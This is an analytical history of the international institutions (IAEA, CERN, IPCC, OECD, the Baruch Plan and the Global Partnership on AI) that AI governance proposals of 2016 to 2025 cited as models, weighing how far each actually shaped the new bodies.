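# Historical precedents behind the AI governance institutions of 2023 to 2025

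## The model organisations, and what counts as influence

In 2023 heads of AI companies, heads of government and the UN Secretary-General called for new international bodies to govern artificial intelligence, and many of them named an existing organisation as the model: an "IAEA for AI", after the agency that inspects nuclear plants, a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory at Geneva, or an "IPCC for AI", after the panel that assesses climate science. By the end of 2025 several governments had instead set up national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and usually have no power to regulate. Governments had also held a series of summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in England, and had commissioned an international report on AI safety from independent experts. The G7 had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers, the Council of Europe had opened a human rights treaty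 on AI for signature, American and Chinese officials had held brief talks, and the UN General Assembly had voted to create a scientific panel. No international inspector had the right to enter a data centre, and no shared laboratory existed.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) grew out of a workshop on these analogies that the company, itself an AI developer, held in October 2023 with specialists on institutions from civil aviation to banking supervision. In its foreword, Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Natasha Crampton concluded that asking which functions AI governance needs was more useful than asking which analogy fits AI best. That may be sound advice for someone designing an institution, but it doesn't answer the historical question of what the new bodies took from the old ones. Answering that question requires looking at the old ones in detail.

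### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA began with President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed an agency that would take in nuclear material from advanced countries and distribute it for medicine, farming, research and electricity. Governments agreed its founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and the Agency opened in Vienna the following year.

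Under the IAEA Statute, a member planning a civilian nuclear project can ask the Agency for material, equipment, expertise or help in finding finance. In return, it promises not to use that help for any military purpose and accepts "safeguards", the Agency's term for the checks meant to detect a diversion to weapons. The Agency may examine the design of a reactor, demand operating records and send inspectors, who have "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. Under the Statute, these powers cover only projects that the Agency has helped and activities that governments have asked it to check, so a country that requests neither help nor checks does not have to admit inspectors.

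The exchange never worked as Eisenhower had imagined. According to Trevor Findlay's chapter on the IAEA in the Microsoft volume, the United States began supplying other countries directly, under its own safeguards agreements, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. More states also started their own programmes. The Agency owes its present importance to a second bargain, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970. Under Article III, every party without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. The same article forbids all parties to provide nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons except under safeguards, so a government that refuses inspection also loses most of its suppliers. In return, Article IV recognises a right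 to civilian nuclear energy and requires all parties to help one another with equipment and knowledge.

The treaty does not require inspections in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, which it recognises as nuclear powers because they had exploded a weapon before 1967. Under voluntary offers from these states, the Agency checks selected facilities.

Day to day, safeguards resemble an audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where. Some 200 inspectors, supported by analysts, then check the declaration using measurements, seals, cameras, samples and satellite pictures. This works well for declared material but much less well for hidden material, as the discovery of a secret Iraqi weapons programme in 1991 showed. The Agency responded by negotiating an Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and access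 to more places.

Even with the protocol, certainty is hard to reach. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites for 2024. It could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for only 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol in force. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still looking for undeclared activity.

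A Board of Governors representing 35 governments holds most of the Agency's power. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects states to the other 22 for two-year terms (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. Almost all decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds.

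When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The IAEA has little power to act directly, though Wasil and colleagues slightly overstate this when they write that it has no authority to do so. The Board can cut off the Agency's own help and ask for materials back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator. Decisions on trade sanctions and military force belong to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

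A recent case went through both stages. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, reported 23 votes in favour, with China, Russia and Niger against. She judged sanctions unlikely because China and Russia, though outvoted on the Board, could block them in the Security Council.

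Companies have almost no place in this structure. Governments ran nearly all of the nuclear industry in the 1950s, so the Agency dealt with governments. Findlay regards its long-standing distance from industry as a flaw. Private companies lead AI development, so the same gap in an AI agency would matter from the start.

### The Baruch Plan

The IAEA was the second, more modest attempt at international control of nuclear energy. In March 1946 a group of consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would hold a worldwide monopoly over most of the nuclear industry. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official American history, the consultants relied more on international ownership of the dangerous plants and materials than on inspection. They deliberately left out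 enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to negotiate at the UN, added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban nuclear weapons first and discuss controls only afterwards, and that the veto stay. The UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

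The two sides argued openly about the veto, but they probably had deeper disagreements. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, includes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. The cables show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but within the Security Council system, where he kept his veto. Washington refused to surrender its weapons before adequate controls existed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", citing conflicting interests around the world and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. On that reading, a compromise over the veto would not have saved the plan.

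The IAEA's founders asked for much less ten years later. Governments kept their nuclear plants and weapons, and the power to punish violations stayed with the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

### CERN

European governments founded the European Organization for Nuclear Research, known as CERN from the initials of an earlier French name, to build accelerators that none of them could afford alone and to bring together scientists from countries recently at war. It has no policing role. Twelve states signed the founding treaty in 1953, and it came into force on 29 September 1954.

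CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. However, a member state may withhold its own information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

Every three years the CERN Council, in which all member states sit, sets each state's share of the budget based on its average net national income over the three latest years with statistics. A country with a fifth of the members' combined income would pay about a fifth of the budget, unless the Council had set a lower ceiling to protect the largest payers. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former Director-General of CERN who wrote the chapter on it for Microsoft, adds that members pay their regular contributions in cash, which lets the laboratory buy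 through open bidding. He finds that at ITER, an international fusion project where members mostly supply components, splitting the work between national suppliers raised costs and caused technical trouble.

Formally, each state has one vote regardless of how much it contributes, but in practice the large contributors have secured some protection. In 1991 the members decided that recommendations from the Finance Committee must have the support of states paying 55 per cent of the contributions, as well as the ordinary majority. They later raised the figure to 70 per cent.

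The founders put the laboratory at a single site, Geneva, for its central position and Swiss neutrality, and it has since spread over the French border. Physicists travel there to use the machines, though many build detector parts at their home universities and ship them to CERN. Llewellyn Smith put the number of users at over 13,000 in 2024, about four times the number of staff. A state that falls too far behind with its payments automatically loses its vote, though the Council can let it vote if the reasons for not paying were beyond its control. The Council has no say over the research that members do elsewhere, a limit that matters for proposals to use a "CERN for AI" as a means of control. Llewellyn Smith expects an AI organisation to need mainly staff and computing power, which takes far less time to acquire than an accelerator takes to build.

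### The IPCC, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7

In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, scientists assess published research. Government delegates then agree on each sentence of the summary for policymakers, a procedure known as line-by-line approval. A government that has approved a summary finds it awkward to dispute the findings later. The IPCC cannot make any government cut its emissions or adopt a policy.

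The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based group of mostly rich democracies that compares its members' policies and drafts common standards. Its governing council can adopt binding decisions, but only with members' consent, and many of its standards, including its 2019 AI principles, are non-binding recommendations. If a member ignores a recommendation, the OECD can do little more than embarrass it by publishing a critical review.

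The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, drafts treaties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members must obey the European Court of Human Rights when they lose a case there. A new treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and the Council can open it to countries outside Europe.

The G7 is a yearly meeting of the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no legal power over its members, so it produces soft law, meaning written rules that states or companies agree to follow without a legal obligation. It turns to other organisations for work that continues after a summit. In March 2024, for example, its ministers asked the OECD to help monitor the G7's code for AI developers.

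### Four kinds of influence

A new institution can resemble an older one for several reasons, and each needs its own proof.

A stated model is a precedent that the founders named in a speech, a mandate or an official document. The evidence is the text itself, and its date and author matter. A minister who draws the comparison three years after the founding may be describing what the body has become. Even a statement from the time of the founding shows only that the founders had the precedent in mind, or wanted their audience to think of it, and is weak evidence that they copied its procedures.

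The evidence that a rule was copied is a clause or procedure in the new text that matches one in an older text. A match can mislead, because drafters draw on a common stock of phrases. The UN Charter of 1945, the CERN Convention and the IAEA Statute, which came three years after the Convention, all say in similar words that staff may not "seek or receive instructions" from any government or outside authority. The IAEA's drafters were almost certainly working from the Charter. The next sentence of the Charter's Article 100 tells officials to refrain from any action that might reflect on their position, and the IAEA Statute repeats it almost word for word, while the CERN Convention has nothing like it. A reader who compared only the Convention and the Statute might wrongly conclude that the IAEA had borrowed from CERN. A match is strongest as evidence when the wording is distinctive and no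 earlier text explains it.

Governments can also skip the drafting and give the new task to a reused body, meaning an existing organisation, office or staff. A mandate, a budget or a list of personnel will prove the reuse. The NPT assigned inspection to the IAEA, which was by then more than ten years old, and the Agency's habits carried over to the new task. Findlay points out the awkward result that India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, can win seats on the IAEA's Board as members of the Agency and judge states accused of breaking their NPT safeguards obligations.

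Where none of this evidence exists, there is only a resemblance that observers have noticed. Wasil and colleagues, citing earlier scholars, state that governments modelled the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on the IAEA. Both organisations have inspectors, a Director-General and an elected council of governments. The claim may well be correct, but establishing it would take a statement from the negotiators or a matching clause, rather than a scholar's remark and a similar structure.

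A precedent can influence an institution in more than one way, and founders can praise a precedent without adopting its rules. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that governments should take inspiration from the IPCC and proposed an international panel of experts to report on the science of AI. The IPCC was therefore a stated model for the report that followed. Governments nominated advisers, who could comment on drafts, but the writers and their chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, decided what the report would contain. Governments did not approve its summary line by line, so the procedure that ties them to the IPCC's findings was not a copied rule.

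## First attempts to borrow for AI, 2016 to 2022

President Emmanuel Macron of France held up the IPCC as a model for AI in 2018, before Sunak did. In 2016, a Japanese minister had asked the G7 to work on voluntary principles for AI developers, an approach the group returned to in 2023 with its Hiroshima Code. Both attempts came well before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI moved up governments' agendas. The French project lost nearly all the features it shared with the IPCC, while the Japanese one led to a text whose wording now appears in binding law.

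### The International Panel on AI

On 7 June 2018, shortly before a G7 summit in Canada, the Canadian and French governments called for an "international study group" on AI. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) describes a group of government experts, joined by specialists from science, industry and civil society, that would work independently with a small permanent staff. The statement does not mention the IPCC, but in a speech at UNESCO's Paris headquarters on 12 November, Macron promised to use France's coming G7 presidency to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC" (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). The OECD would help on innovation and UNESCO on ethics.

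A founder named the IPCC as a model at the time of the founding, but there is much less evidence that the founders copied its rules. In December 2018 the two governments presented a mandate for what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the text released by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, on subjects from technical advances to human rights and cultural diversity. Expert assessments for governments resemble the IPCC's work, but the mandate lacks the IPCC's procedure for governments to approve findings. A government could therefore have requested a report and then ignored it without contradicting a summary it had approved.

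An article from the United Nations University recommended the IPCC as a starting point for an inclusive and legitimate process. Eline Chivot argued in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"* that it was the wrong model, because climate science has an objective truth to assess, whereas no panel can settle ethical questions or decide how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technical progress. This is a fair objection to much of the proposed panel's mandate, whose sample themes included trust, equity and the "acceptance and adoption" of AI. It applies less to the mandate's first subject, scientific and technological advances, where experts can at least report what researchers have found and where they disagree.

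The United States raised the objection that changed the project. By May 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2019), Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 member missing, and it was still refusing to join after that summer's leaders' summit in Biarritz, where France had planned to launch the panel. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, explained the American position in WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (early 2020). She feared that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and hold back the technology. She also thought it would duplicate work at the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had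 endorsed.

### The Global Partnership on AI

By then the project had a new name, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), the fullest account of the episode, attributes the change to American membership, saying the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. The dates do not quite fit, because WIRED reported the new name while the United States was still refusing to join. France and Canada may well have dropped the old name to persuade it to join.

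The United States joined later in 2020, after negotiating limits on what the partnership could do. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said his team had worked to make clear that it "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body", as Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* reported. He also presented the partnership as a check on China. According to Brookings, the Americans supported placing it at the OECD and basing it on the OECD's principles. Macron had also wanted the OECD's support from the beginning. He had announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host the secretariat, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

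Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI on 15 June 2020. The UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave it the task of bridging "the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. The statement does not mention assessments at members' request, which were central to the 2018 mandate. Experts sat in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The founders also asked them to study how AI could help against COVID-19. A centre in Montreal supported the first two groups. Inria, the French national institute for computing research, ran a centre in Paris that supported the other two.

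GPAI's groups carried out projects and met at a yearly plenary, but Brookings found "a dearth of useful outputs". Although the partnership was meant to produce research, Brookings counted its growth from 15 members to 29 as its most demonstrable success. The compromise that had brought the United States in was part of the problem. Many experts joined believing that they would recommend policy, but the American government and some large European ones insisted that GPAI should supply practical tools and leave policy to officials meeting elsewhere.

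The way the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was organised added to its problems. The Montreal and Paris centres ran all the substantive work, so other members saw little reason to treat the partnership as theirs. These members also had trouble funding it, because it is difficult for a government to send money to a centre that belongs to another government. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, whereas CERN can rely on compulsory contributions from its members. The uncertainty over funding led to frequent staff changes at GPAI. Brookings estimates that any new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

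Brookings plainly favours the OECD, so its contrast between a struggling partnership and a productive OECD deserves some caution. Its account of the partnership's confused mission is more credible because it matches what Kratsios said in 2020.

In July 2024 the partnership and the OECD combined their AI work under the GPAI name. Members of the OECD's working party on AI governance joined the partnership, and the two expert networks merged. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the partnership has 46 member countries and the European Union. To join, a country must adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation, win the consent of all existing members and pay €20,000 a year. If all 46 countries paid that amount, the fees would total €920,000, far below the Brookings minimum, so the partnership still needs the OECD's own budget and voluntary contributions. The partnership's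 stated model had been the IPCC, but its work was now a new task for an existing body, the OECD.

The United States was still on the partnership's membership list in 2026. In February, SpaceDaily reported that Kratsios, then leading the American delegation to a summit in New Delhi, had said "We totally reject global governance of AI". Membership is consistent with that statement if the partnership does not count as governance, and Kratsios had negotiated roughly that status for it six years earlier.

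### From Takamatsu to the OECD AI Principles

Japan started the other line of work on 29 April 2016, when G7 ministers responsible for information technology met at Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese communications minister, proposed international principles for AI research and development and handed out a list of eight: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, refers to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security. The OECD had issued the privacy guidelines as a recommendation in 1980, so Japan was proposing for AI a kind of instrument that rich countries had used for personal data for over thirty years.

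Accounts of the reaction differ slightly. Takaichi told reporters that the other ministers generally supported further discussion, according to The Japan Times (2016). Yukiko Tsuchiya said in a later presentation (2018) that the other countries had agreed that the G7 should lead international talks toward a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework. In both accounts, the ministers agreed to a discussion but not to the eight principles themselves.

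*G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, among the observers at the 2016 meeting. The OECD held a forum on AI later that year and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to convene an expert group, whose more than 50 members came from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned its work into a draft recommendation in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019.

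The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts. The first contains five principles for everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI:

- AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge its output.
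- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives.
- The people and organisations responsible should answer for how their systems work.

The second part recommends that governments invest in research, build up data and computing infrastructure, adapt regulation, prepare workers for change and co-operate with other countries.

Most of the eight principles Takaichi proposed in 2016 have counterparts in the OECD text, but words such as "transparency" and "accountability" were common in discussions of AI by 2019, so their presence is weak evidence of copying. The sequence of meetings is better evidence of Japan's influence, and Brookings calls the G7 meetings of 2016 and 2017 the catalyst for the OECD text. Takaichi's principle of human control over AI systems had no clear equivalent until 2024, when the OECD added an explicit provision for overriding, repairing or shutting down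 a harmful system.

In June 2019, a month after the OECD vote, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. Japan chaired that summit too. China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not the OECD, so the principles gained the support of governments that had no vote on the original.

### How an OECD recommendation works

A specialist committee normally drafts an OECD recommendation and sends it to the Council, where every member has a seat. Under the OECD's founding convention of 1960, the Council acts by mutual agreement, although a member may abstain without stopping the others. The United States could therefore have blocked the AI Recommendation but chose to support it, while staying out of the French and Canadian panel that same year.

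An OECD recommendation, unlike a decision of the OECD Council, has no legal force. The OECD calls it a political commitment and expects governments that accept it to do their best to follow it. Countries outside the organisation can also adhere, and eight had done so by December 2023, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), which studies OECD rules in another field, attributes any influence they have to the peer pressure the organisation creates by publishing information and comparing countries' performance.

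For AI, that information comes mainly from a survey in which the OECD asks national officials twice a year to report their policies. It publishes the answers in an online database. The committee must also report to the Council on how governments are carrying out the Recommendation. In its first report, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions and found that 41 of the 46 adhering countries had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017.

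Those figures show a great deal of activity, but not that the Recommendation caused it. Canada and France both had AI strategies before the OECD's experts first met. Governments also supply the information about themselves. Some told the OECD that the principles were too general to turn into practical measures, and several thought that they would need regulation as well. Peer pressure works best when a government can see that it has fallen behind, which is hard to establish for a principle such as fairness.

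The clearest sign of the Recommendation's influence is its definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The OECD revised the wording in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate text and images. The European Union then copied the updated definition from this non-binding text into a regulation, the AI Act, and the Council of Europe copied it into a treaty, its AI convention, for which preparatory work had begun in 2019.

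UNESCO's member states, 193 at the time, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, giving it the backing of more countries than the OECD text. It too lacks legal force and relies on governments to report what they have done, but it goes further than the OECD text in places, for example by opposing the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China took part as a member. The United States, home to the largest AI companies, was not a member when the text was adopted, having left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It returned in 2023.

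### What was ready in 2023

When governments turned to advanced AI in 2023, they had a shared definition of AI and a committee that could revise it within months. They also had a secretariat with a policy database and several years of work on AI. The G7 used the secretariat that year to ask its members about the risks and benefits of generative AI.

Many of the people had also worked together. The OECD's list of participants in its 2018 expert group includes Edward Teather of the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, Adam Murray of the US State Department and Jim Kurose, who handled AI at the White House. The list does not show how much those contacts mattered later. Yoshua Bengio's career connects the two periods more directly. When GPAI launched in 2020, Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* described him as the group's star recruit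 and a co-chair of its working group on responsible AI. Three years later the British government chose him to lead the expert report that Sunak had compared to the work of the IPCC.

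## The calls of 2023 for an IAEA, a CERN or an IPCC for AI

The OECD could define AI and compare national policies, but it could not inspect a company or run a laboratory. From spring 2023, company leaders, politicians and scholars asked for organisations that could. Most named an older institution as the model, though people who named the same one often wanted different things.

### OpenAI, Sunak and an inspector for AI

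On 22 May three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They described an international authority over every project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

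Altman and his colleagues proposed that companies first adopt some of the agency's future rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then apply them. Tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable. They wanted the agency to deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

These powers go well beyond the IAEA's, which cannot tell a state how many reactors to run. States accept IAEA inspections in exchange for access to technology, but OpenAI's leaders did not explain what a government would receive for admitting inspectors to its companies.

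OpenAI's leaders judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies. The threshold was therefore convenient for the company, because the agency would not have inspected the products OpenAI was then selling. Altman was less receptive to rules that might cover those products. He said OpenAI would leave Europe if the EU classed its technology as "high-risk", then withdrew the remark, according to Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*.

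In the same month, the Elders, a group of former world leaders, made a proposal closer to the original IAEA. They wanted the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating an "International AI Safety Agency", with the IAEA and the NPT as models. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of such proposals, notes that the Elders also wanted the agency to share AI's benefits with poorer countries. That would have restored the exchange missing from OpenAI's version.

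Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May. According to NDTV, *The Times* reported on 3 June that his office was considering a global AI authority in London modelled on the IAEA. A few days later Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* described a three-part plan that he was taking to Washington: an international summit in the autumn, a watchdog similar to the IAEA, and a research body "under the auspices of CERN". Information Age reported only that CERN had inspired the research plans. CERN was probably a model for a new body rather than an existing institution that would run it, since CERN is a physics laboratory.

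AFP's *UK to host world's first AI summit* (2023) reported that Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before he met President Biden. The details of the watchdog and the laboratory come from press accounts of what his office was considering, which are weaker evidence of the intended model than a speech or a mandate would be. Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister, supported both the watchdog and the laboratory and wanted "western governments" to back the research, whereas the IAEA's members include China and Russia.

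Critics quoted in Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023) doubted that Britain had enough influence outside the European Union to lead such a project. American and EU officials had met in Sweden in May to discuss rules for AI without inviting the British. Sunak replied that no democracy except the United States could match Britain's AI companies, investment and research.

At a press briefing on 12 June, António Guterres said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA when a reporter asked whether the UN should convene talks on AI (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). Asked to say more, he praised the IAEA as a solid institution based on knowledge, with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create such an agency for AI.

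Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023), a Reuters report, presented the UN chief's remarks as support for the AI executives' proposal, but the remarks were more guarded. He did not mention thresholds, audits or limits on deployment, and he said it was unclear what some developers meant when they asked for regulation. In the same briefing he warned that norms for fast-moving technology would probably be out of date the next day, and he recommended codes of conduct and other soft law that governments, companies and scientists could keep revising. A treaty like the IAEA's, which took governments years to negotiate and is hard to amend, fits badly with that advice.

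### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

On 13 June, the day after Guterres spoke, the former British prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published a joint report on AI policy, *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023). The report proposed a laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, that would "loosely resemble a version of CERN for AI". Sentinel would test advanced systems, look for ways to interpret and control them, and advise governments on coming developments. It would also become the "brain" of an international regulator that worked somewhat like the IAEA, and would take on that regulatory role itself within five years.

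Sentinel was to follow the most capable systems closely and advance capabilities only if safety improved too. If its staff expected superintelligent abilities within two years, for example, they could help coordinate a slowdown. Companies might hand over their code voluntarily at first, then be legally required to do so if enough countries agreed. Macon-Cooney and colleagues cited DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide to the cost, and argued that it would be better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter.

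Sentinel had little in common with CERN apart from the idea of scientists from several countries working together at a public laboratory. Britain would have launched it alone, without a treaty, and invited allies to join later. CERN must share its results, but Sentinel would have kept dangerous models secret. It would also have kept some of its tests secret so that developers could not train their systems to pass them.

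Others used the CERN comparison for a project to build powerful AI. The Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network (LAION), which promotes open-source AI, wanted the United States and its allies to build a shared supercomputing centre. Maas and Villalobos report that the centre would have had at least 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used to train AI. By comparison, Macon-Cooney and colleagues implied that OpenAI had used about 30,000 to train one model. LAION's centre would have been open, like CERN, and elected institutions in the participating countries would have overseen it.

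Andrea Miotti's "Multilateral AGI Consortium", or MAGIC, would also have built advanced AI, but in secret and as the world's only advanced AI facility. It would have released its discoveries only after showing that they were safe. A worldwide ban would have stopped everyone else from building systems that used more than a set amount of computing power. MAGIC is therefore much closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which was also meant to be a monopoly, than to CERN. Daniel Dewey had earlier made a similar proposal that drew openly on the Baruch Plan, and he conceded that it might be politically impossible.

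OpenAI's leaders also suggested in their May post that major governments could set up a joint project and bring many existing developers into it, or could agree on a yearly limit to the growth of AI capability. A minister who supported a "CERN for AI" in mid-2023 might therefore have meant either a safety laboratory that tried not to advance the technology or a project whose main purpose was to advance it.

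### The Security Council and an IPCC for AI

On 18 July the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the IPCC. ICAO is the UN agency that sets standards for international flights and reviews how well states apply them. The new body would reduce AI's risks, run any monitoring and governance that countries agreed on, and help them benefit from the technology.

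The three models range from an inspectorate to a panel that only assesses research. By naming all three, Guterres left member states to decide how strong the new body should be. He was far more specific about autonomous weapons, calling for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban those that work without human control.

Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, used only the IPCC as a model. In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, she called for a similar body to study AI's risks and benefits, "with scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". Her list included companies but not governments, which have a central role in the IPCC. She described the IPCC as a source of the latest science for policymakers and did not mention its approval procedure.

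The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also cited the IPCC. They wanted a scientific body, independent of rivalries between governments, to advise on questions as basic as what AI is. Geoff Mulgan and others extended the comparison by proposing a "Global AI Observatory". According to Maas and Villalobos, it would have kept a database of AI incidents and a register of important systems, offered governments model laws, and published a yearly report. Unlike the IPCC, which works from published research, the observatory would have needed a steady supply of new information, much of it presumably from companies.

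### What the scholars proposed

In July 2023, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues started with the tasks that might need international action, such as setting standards or giving poorer countries access to AI, and grouped them into four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and another was an OpenAI contractor. Yoshua Bengio was also an author.

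A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess the technology's opportunities and risks. Its precedents include the IPCC and a similar panel on biodiversity. Ho and colleagues thought the main difficulties would be the lack of research to assess and the danger of political interference. The latest IPCC assessment had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers, far more than existed on the risks of advanced AI. They suggested that the commission could adopt line-by-line approval if legitimacy mattered most, but warned that AI lacked an established science, like climate science, that could withstand political pressure. Because AI was changing so fast, they thought less formal panels of scientific advisers might work better.

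An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly check compliance. Checks could range from governments' own reports to inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues pointed to the IAEA, ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The organisation would have trouble writing standards quickly enough, deciding which systems to cover and persuading states to join. Members could offer computing power or access to advanced AI as a reward for joining, or refuse imports of AI from countries the organisation had not certified.

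A third proposal, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would have governments and companies develop or buy advanced AI and make it available to countries that the market serves badly. Its precedents included Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, and the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel. Access alone would achieve little where people lack electricity, training or local companies able to use the technology. Wider access could also spread dangerous abilities, since the same system can be used for peaceful and harmful purposes.

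The fourth institution, an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and the fusion project ITER, would give leading researchers the computing power and models to study safety on a large scale. Companies might refuse to share their best models for fear of theft. Ho and colleagues noted that researchers can design tests without seeing a model's inner workings, though other research requires full access. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems, so Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments.

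Ho and colleagues recommended none of the four institutions outright. They concluded that each task was worthwhile but that an international institution might not be the best way to do it. Their position was much more hesitant than the phrases "IAEA for AI" and "CERN for AI" suggest.

Maas and Villalobos covered far more proposals, including some from well before 2023. They sorted them into seven models according to what each institution would do:

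- build scientific consensus
- build political consensus and set norms
- coordinate policy and regulation
- enforce standards or restrictions
- respond to emergencies and keep relations stable
- carry out joint research
- distribute benefits and access

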